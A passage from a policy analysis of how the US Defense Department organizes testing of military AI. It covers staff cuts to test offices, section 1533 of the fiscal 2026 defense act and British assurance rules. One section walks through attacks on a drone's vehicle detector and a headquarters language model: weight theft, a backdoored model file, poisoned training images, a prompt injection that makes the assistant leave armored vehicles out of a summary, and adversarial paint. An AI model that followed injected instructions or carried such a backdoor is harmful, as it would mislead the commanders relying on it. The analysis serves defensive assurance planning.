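In May 2025 Hegseth cut the operational test office, DOT&E, more directly, ordering it to shrink to 30 civilians, 15 service members and one senior executive, about half its previous staff. He expected this to save more than $300 million a year. Congress created the office by law, so Hegseth could not abolish it, but the law sets no minimum number of employees.

DOT&E's requests for more testers and for staff with software and data skills are better evidence of the cut's effect than its count of cyber assessments for fiscal 2025, which covers only four months after Hegseth's order. An office of 46 could still set standards for a test of the drone's detector and judge the results, but it would need other organizations to print the patterns and fly the drone.

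### Small offices or a leadership choice?

Advocates of the cyber placement can argue from this history that a small office has few defenders and that a deputy secretary can move it with a memo. If the testers were 240 people in a cyber workforce of 240,000, they would be harder to single out, and they would work beside red teams that the secretary sometimes cannot eliminate without a certification to Congress.

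The cuts may reflect what the Pentagon's leaders wanted. Vincent reports that use of Maven and investment in it have surged this year, after the department's leaders ordered that it become a permanent program. Maven belongs to the same office that lost its technology directorate and no longer lists a deputy for assurance. If the office's small size fully explained the cuts, Maven should have suffered too.

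Leaders who want fewer delays can cut model testing whether it belongs to a cyber organization or a separate office. In the same fiscal 2026 budget, the Army removed funding for a cyber program's red team that was supposed to test the Army's AI. The Pentagon has also suspended the second phase of its cybersecurity certification for contractors, and Hegseth has called authorizations and testing "blockers".

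The evidence favors the leadership explanation, though not by a wide margin. Some of the departures came from a government-wide effort to reduce staff, which could have removed testers even if no leader disliked testing. A small office is also more vulnerable to such cuts because it may depend on a few people whom nobody else can replace. Placing the testers in a cyber organization might therefore protect them somewhat from general cuts, but not much from a secretary who thinks their tests take too long.

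A separate office has one modest advantage here, which is that outsiders can see what happens to it. Reporters noticed when the chief AI office lost a directorate and when names disappeared from its website. The Army's cut to its AI red team appears in the details of a small budget line. A cyber commander who reassigned six model testers to network defense might leave no public trace.

Legislation can protect an office better than size can. According to the Congressional Research Service, senior defense officials reportedly thought that the Defense Innovation Unit, which buys commercial technology for the military, had less influence when it reported to the under secretary for research and engineering. In the fiscal 2024 defense act, Congress ordered the unit's director to report directly to the secretary of defense. Congress could require the same of the head of an AI test office.

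But DOT&E's director already reported to the secretary, and the office still lost half its staff. To protect testers' jobs, Congress would have to set a minimum number of testers or require the secretary to certify that cutting them would do no harm. Either rule would work equally well whether the testers were in a cyber organization or in their own office.

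## Can the work be divided between cyber organizations and AI testers?

Cyber organizations control the checkpoint, and AI testers know how to measure whether a model works under attack, so a military could give each the part it does well. The best division varies by attack, depending on how the attacker gets in, who would notice, which test would find the weakness, and who can compel a fix.

### Five attacks, from the server to the truck

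An intruder could copy the detector's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, from the contractor's server by ordinary means, such as a stolen password or a dishonest employee. The contractor's security staff might notice a large transfer in their logs, but the drone's crew would see no change because the detector would work as before. A penetration test of the server would find the weakness. The program office can make the contractor fix it if the contract allows, but nobody can get the stolen copy back.

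Congress has given this case a lot of attention. According to the Congressional Research Service, section 6601 of the fiscal 2026 act requires the NSA director to write guidance on defending AI against theft or sabotage by hostile states. Vincent reports that the Banks-Gillibrand bill would require large AI contractors to tell the Pentagon who has access to their model weights, and to certify at least every 90 days that the information is still accurate.

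AI testers can do their part before any theft happens. If they measure the detector's robust accuracy against an attacker with full access to the model, the authorizing official will already know how it would perform after an enemy steals it. If they assume the weights will stay secret, they will have to test it again after a theft.

In the second case, the enemy swaps the model file on a server somewhere between the contractor and the drone. A technician can catch this by computing the file's hash, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the file, and comparing it with the contractor's. This does not help if the enemy altered the published model before the contractor downloaded it, because the contractor's hash then comes from a file that already had the backdoor. A malware scan may find malicious code in the file, but only somebody who has trigger-detection software and knows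 its limits has a chance of finding a backdoor in the weights. The authorizing official can refuse the file, and the NSA director can order agencies to stop using the published model.

Poisoning public training data requires no access to the contractor at all. The enemy uploads its doctored photographs of tanks, labeled "truck", to a public collection and waits for the contractor to download them. Somebody who knows vehicles could notice the wrong labels, but only by looking. Suppose the collection has 200,000 pictures and 400 of them, or 0.2%, are doctored. The chance that a random sample of $n$ pictures includes at least one is approximately

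$$1-(1-0.002)^n$$

The chance of finding at least one altered picture is about 63% if an analyst checks 500 pictures and 95% if the analyst checks 1,500. At 20 seconds a picture, checking 1,500 would take about a day, which is little work for a military program. The analyst could still miss an enemy's subtler changes, so testers would also have to examine the trained model for triggers. The program office can compel a fix by refusing to accept the detector until the contractor retrains it on clean data.

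An attacker can put a prompt injection in a document that an analyst gives to the headquarters language model, which works as a staff assistant. If the injected instructions make the model leave the armored vehicles near the bridge out of its summary, only somebody who read the original would notice. Testers can find the weakness by planting many such documents and counting how often the assistant follows the instructions.

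Cyber staff can limit what the assistant can do, for example by preventing it from sending messages or opening other files, and the authorizing official can require those limits before it runs. These limits would contain the damage from many injections, but not from this one, because the assistant needs no special permissions to leave out a sentence. To deal with this injection, either the supplier has to make the model more resistant or the headquarters has to assign a person to check important summaries.

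Painting the truck involves no contact with any computer. The crew would notice the attack only if they checked the video themselves or troops on the ground reported trucks that the detector had missed. Finding the weakness requires field trials with adaptive patterns. The official can restrict the drone's use, and the program office can demand a better detector if the contract sets a performance threshold.

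| Case | Way in | Who would notice | Test that finds the weakness | Who can compel a fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stolen weights | Break-in or insider at the contractor | Contractor's security staff | Penetration test | Program office, through the contract |
| Tampered model file | File server or download site | Whoever compares fingerprints, or nobody if the tampering came earlier | File check and malware scan; trigger detection | Authorizing official; NSA director in an emergency |
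| Poisoned public data | Public image collection | A reviewer who knows vehicles | Label sampling; trigger detection | Program office |
| Prompt injection | A document an analyst supplies | Someone who reads the original | Repeated adaptive attacks; check of permissions | Authorizing official for permissions; program office for the model |
| Painted vehicle | The drone's camera | Crew or troops on the ground | Field trials with adaptive patterns | Authorizing official for limits on use; program office for the detector |

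The UK government's *Cyber security risks to artificial intelligence* similarly separates vulnerabilities specific to AI from those of traditional software at each stage of a system's life. But the tampered file and the prompt injection each involve both kinds of vulnerability in a single attack.

### Which functions go where

The next table assigns the five functions in each case. "AI" means AI testers, whichever organization employs them. The assignments are a judgment about which group suits each function. Current US law does not require them, and Memorandum 11 assigns test methods to the NSA director.

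| Case | Policy | Test methods | Testing | Authorization | Incident response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stolen weights | Cyber | Cyber | Cyber | Cyber | Cyber |
| Tampered model file | Cyber | Both | Both | Cyber | Cyber |
| Poisoned public data | Cyber | AI | AI | Cyber | AI |
| Prompt injection | Cyber | AI | Both | Cyber | Both |
| Painted vehicle | Cyber | AI | AI | Cyber | AI |

Policy and authorization stay with cyber organizations in every row because the drone is one system. If two officials could each approve part of it, each might assume the other had dealt with the paint. The policy would still have to mention evasion, which section 1512 of the fiscal 2026 act does not.

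Incident response is the hardest function to divide, because at first nobody knows which attack has happened, or whether there was one. When the detector misses trucks in one valley, the cause could be a tampered file, poisoned data, paint on the trucks or bad light. One office has to take the crew's report, and cyber organizations are the obvious choice because they already take reports of network incidents. They could check within an hour whether the file's hash matches the original. If it does, a standing rule should require them to pass the case to AI testers the same day. Otherwise, the case may sit in a queue of network incidents because there is no intruder to look for.

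### A cyber checkpoint with outside test results

One way to divide the work is to have an AI test office attack the model while the cyber organization keeps the approval checkpoint. The office chooses the attacks, sets the passing threshold, and runs the tests. The authorizing official may still approve a drone that fails, but must explain the decision in writing. The official must also accept the office's result as evidence and cannot replace it with one from a milder test.

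This arrangement would probably lead to duplicated work. Officials who approve a drone may not trust a test that somebody else designed, and their assessors may ask the contractor to repeat it. If the Army, Navy and Air Force each asked for a repeat of a one-week range test on the same detector, the testing would take four weeks. The Pentagon's AI and cyber offices have had trouble dividing responsibilities before. In November 2024, the DoD Office of Inspector General found that the chief AI office was overdue in issuing its AI policy, and that the lack of a policy had caused confusion between it and the CIO's office.

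To prevent duplication, the Pentagon could put one office outside the cyber chain in charge of the test methods and make its results valid in every service. An official could then order a second test only if the model, the drone or the expected enemy had changed. Congress has already applied part of this idea in section 1533 of the fiscal 2026 act, which requires the Pentagon to have procedures for using outside agencies' assessments of AI models.

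The office that oversees developmental testing is one candidate to take responsibility for the methods. It belongs to the under secretary for research and engineering, whose *Developmental Testing and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence* acknowledges that the tools for assessing AI-enabled systems "are still emerging". The operational test office is more independent of the officials who deliver AI, but it is now very small.

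A single test office could also become a bottleneck. Officials told GAO that the department had reported 378 AI uses as of February 2026. A team that spent one week on each would need more than seven years. Many may need only a few hours of testing at a computer, but the rule should still include a deadline. If the office had not reported within 60 days, for example, the official could decide without its report and tell the secretary why. Congress would have to put the arrangement into law to keep the Barrier Removal Board from waiving it.

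### AI specialists inside cyber red teams

Another option is to post AI specialists permanently to cyber red teams. A mixed team could combine stealing a model with attacking it. It would also be well suited to testing the staff assistant, which requires checking both the model's behavior and its permissions.

The danger is that the specialists would end up doing other work. Suppose a team has two specialists who each work 45 weeks a year, and a field trial takes both of them four weeks, including preparation. They could run 11 trials a year. If network exercises took half their time, they could run only five, even though the team's roster would still list two AI specialists.

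Something similar has happened in the chief AI office, even though AI is its whole purpose. *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that the office's Responsible AI Division had filled three of its 10 authorized positions by February 2026. The division also runs a council that coordinates the Responsible AI program across the department. The council did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025, and officials told GAO that other priorities, including guidance on generative AI, had kept the division from organizing meetings. Two AI specialists on a busy team of network attackers would probably be even easier to divert to other work.

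Outsiders would also find it hard to see this happening. GAO has recommended that the Pentagon set a timeline for defining and identifying its AI workforce. The Pentagon planned to give AI jobs their own codes by September 2026, but said it needed more money to carry out the recommendation in full. As of September 2025, it had given GAO no further information. Without such codes, a congressional committee can't easily count the AI testers in red teams or notice that they have gone.

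A protected budget line would help if the money could pay only for attacks on models, because a team that stopped running them would have money left over at the end of the year. But a commander could still send a specialist elsewhere for a month. Section 1507 of the fiscal 2026 act already protects some cyber red teams from elimination through a certification requirement. As a stronger rule than a budget line, Congress could require a similar certification for any year in which those teams attacked fewer than a set number of models. The teams would still need an outside owner for their methods, because otherwise a commander could meet the quota with easy tests.

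### The standing team in section 1533

Congress has already ordered a third arrangement, a standing team drawn from several offices. The law, in AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1533* (2025), puts the chief AI officer in charge of a "cross-functional team" for assessing models. Its members represent the Pentagon's CIO, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the AI, information and acquisition chiefs of the military departments. The combatant commands and the Joint Staff also send their AI and information chiefs.

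The list includes at least 35 representatives, counting those from the 11 combatant commands that existed when the act passed. Sixteen represent CIO offices, 15 represent AI offices and four represent research or acquisition. Cyber Command gets two seats because it is a combatant command. Congress did not name the NSA or the operational test office, though the secretary can add members.

The team has to write a standard framework for assessing the models that the Pentagon uses, guidelines for models it may use later, and a process for approving particular uses. It also sets levels of assessment according to risk. The framework must contain performance standards, test procedures, security requirements and time periods for validating models. Congress set these dates:

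- June 1, 2026: the secretary establishes the team.
- January 1, 2027: the secretary names "functional leads", organizations with expertise in particular uses of AI.
- June 1, 2027: the team finishes the framework.
- January 1, 2028: the secretary finishes assessing every major AI system.
- December 31, 2030: the team ends, and an office that the secretary has chosen by June 30 takes over its duties.

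The Pentagon does not seem to have said publicly whether the team exists, six months after it was due. The secretary must brief the congressional defense committees within 30 days of completing each of the first four steps, so the committees may know more than the public.

Even if the team keeps to the schedule, its framework may not protect the drone. Congress did not mention attacks in its list of what the framework must contain, so the team could meet the requirements with test procedures that measure only ordinary accuracy. Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026), in *The NDAA*, note that Congress set no thresholds for performance and left terms such as "governance structures" undefined. They also think the timeline may be too slow for AI. The framework is due almost 17 months after Hegseth set the 30-day goal for new models.

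The drone might also escape assessment altogether, because a "major" system must have at least 500 users a year. If the Army bought 60 of the drones and trained three operators for each, the detector would have 180 users. The staff assistant would probably qualify if enough headquarters used it. Basumallik and colleagues warn that some of the most powerful and consequential systems may have few users. Congress could fix this by dropping the minimum for any AI that helps find targets.

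The secretary would have seven months to assess the systems that qualify. If a third of the 378 reported uses counted as major systems, the secretary would have to complete 126 assessments, or 18 a month. Congress did not say who would carry them out, and section 1533 provides no money for them.

If the group fails, it will probably be because nobody is accountable, since it has so many members and no assigned testers. The council on Responsible AI, also drawn from many offices, lapsed for months. Oliverio reports that 29 of the 64 tasks in the Responsible AI plan were still incomplete in April 2026. The fiscal 2026 act also created a steering committee on advanced AI, which Basumallik and colleagues fear could become a "box-checking exercise" because it has no staff or budget of its own and its senior members may delegate the work. That committee must meet every three months, while Section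 1533 sets no meeting schedule.

The White House has not filled the gap. Kane and Chaudhry (2026), in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*, note that Memorandum 11 made assurance one of its four pillars but neither named an office responsible for it nor directed funding to it. The order to the NSA director on test methods covers only part of assurance. They also report that in May 2026 the Pentagon increased the number of AI vendors cleared for its most highly classified networks from one to eight, without a matching increase in its capacity to evaluate their models.

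The team would be more useful if one named official had to sign each assessment and could keep a major system from entering or staying in service by refusing. The chief AI officer is the obvious choice under section 1533, but is also responsible for getting AI into use and might rarely refuse. A test official would have less reason to avoid using the veto. Congress could check how the veto is used by asking at its briefings, in closed session if necessary, for a list of assessed systems with their robust-accuracy figures.

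### The British rules

The United Kingdom divides the work by adding AI requirements to existing processes. The Ministry of Defence's *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024) applies to all British defence projects that include AI. Teams continue to use traditional software assurance, with an "overlay of requirements" for what is new about AI. The cover note tells defence organizations to adapt their existing processes and avoid duplicating them unnecessarily.

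These rules cover the painted truck more clearly than section 1512 does. A security analysis must consider both conventional risks and the possibility that an adversary uses "a misleading input" to make the AI give a wrong output. It must also cover the security of the training data, because poisoned data can cause unsafe behavior.

If a British unit bought the drone, somebody would have to document where all the training photographs came from, including any from third parties. The developers would have to keep a separate set of photographs for verification, which the ministry describes as the job of an independent team. After each weekly retraining, testers would have to check old behavior as well as new. The risk owner would have to hear about any remaining known weakness. If the detector went outside acceptable bounds in service, the unit would have to stop using it until someone at the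 right level had reviewed it.

The ministry also makes specific people accountable for AI. Each of its main budget-holding organizations must appoint a Responsible AI Senior Officer. When a system moves from development to operational use, the receiving organization's officer must understand and accept the risk. Each year, the organizations' boards send a statement, backed by auditable evidence, to the second permanent secretary, one of the ministry's most senior civil servants. Projects with a critical ethical risk rating need the same official's approval or, in exceptional cases, that of ministers. These rules ensure accountability better than section 1533 does, because a named person has to accept the risk.

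The British rules are weaker on testing. They require performance targets, but their sections on verification and security don't set a figure for robust accuracy or assign a team to attack the models. A British project could therefore meet the requirement on misleading inputs with a weak test. In 2024 the ministry had no set competency profiles for AI-specific roles. It also described the rules as an "aiming point or ideal end state" because many of the supporting tools were still in development.

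There is little evidence of how the rules work in practice. The public version replaces references to internal policies with a placeholder, so readers can't see some of the security requirements. The ministry's follow-up report, *Laying the Groundwork* (2025), covers the work of its senior officers, but it is the ministry's account of its own progress. There seem to be no public figures on how many models British testers have attacked or how many systems a senior officer has refused.

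Britain has placed some of its AI security research closer to its cyber organizations. The government announced the Laboratory for AI Security Research at a NATO cyber defence conference in November 2024 (LASR 2024). The University of Oxford's *New national laboratory partnership for AI security research* lists GCHQ, the British counterpart of the NSA, and the National Cyber Security Centre among the partners, alongside universities and civilian ministries. *UK points LASR at AI-based threats to national security* adds the Ministry of Defence's science laboratory to the list and puts the government's initial funding at £8.2 million. It also says that Britain's AI Safety Institute seems to cover much of the same ground, so duplication is a risk in research too.

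LASR's *Mitigating AI Security Risks to Support National Security and Economic Growth* lists the laboratory's aims as connecting researchers with industry and government, strengthening secure practice, sharing insight and bringing research to market. The laboratory could develop better ways to attack a vehicle detector, but someone in the ministry would have to require a drone program to use them.

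The public documents for other European forces are less useful for comparison. The European Defence Agency supports military cooperation among EU countries. Its *Trustworthiness for AI in Defence* includes a working group's risk analysis, which treats adversarial attacks as a security risk and describes how they can target different phases of a model's life. But the analysis does not assign any of the five functions, so a French or German commander would still need national rules to know who should test the drone.
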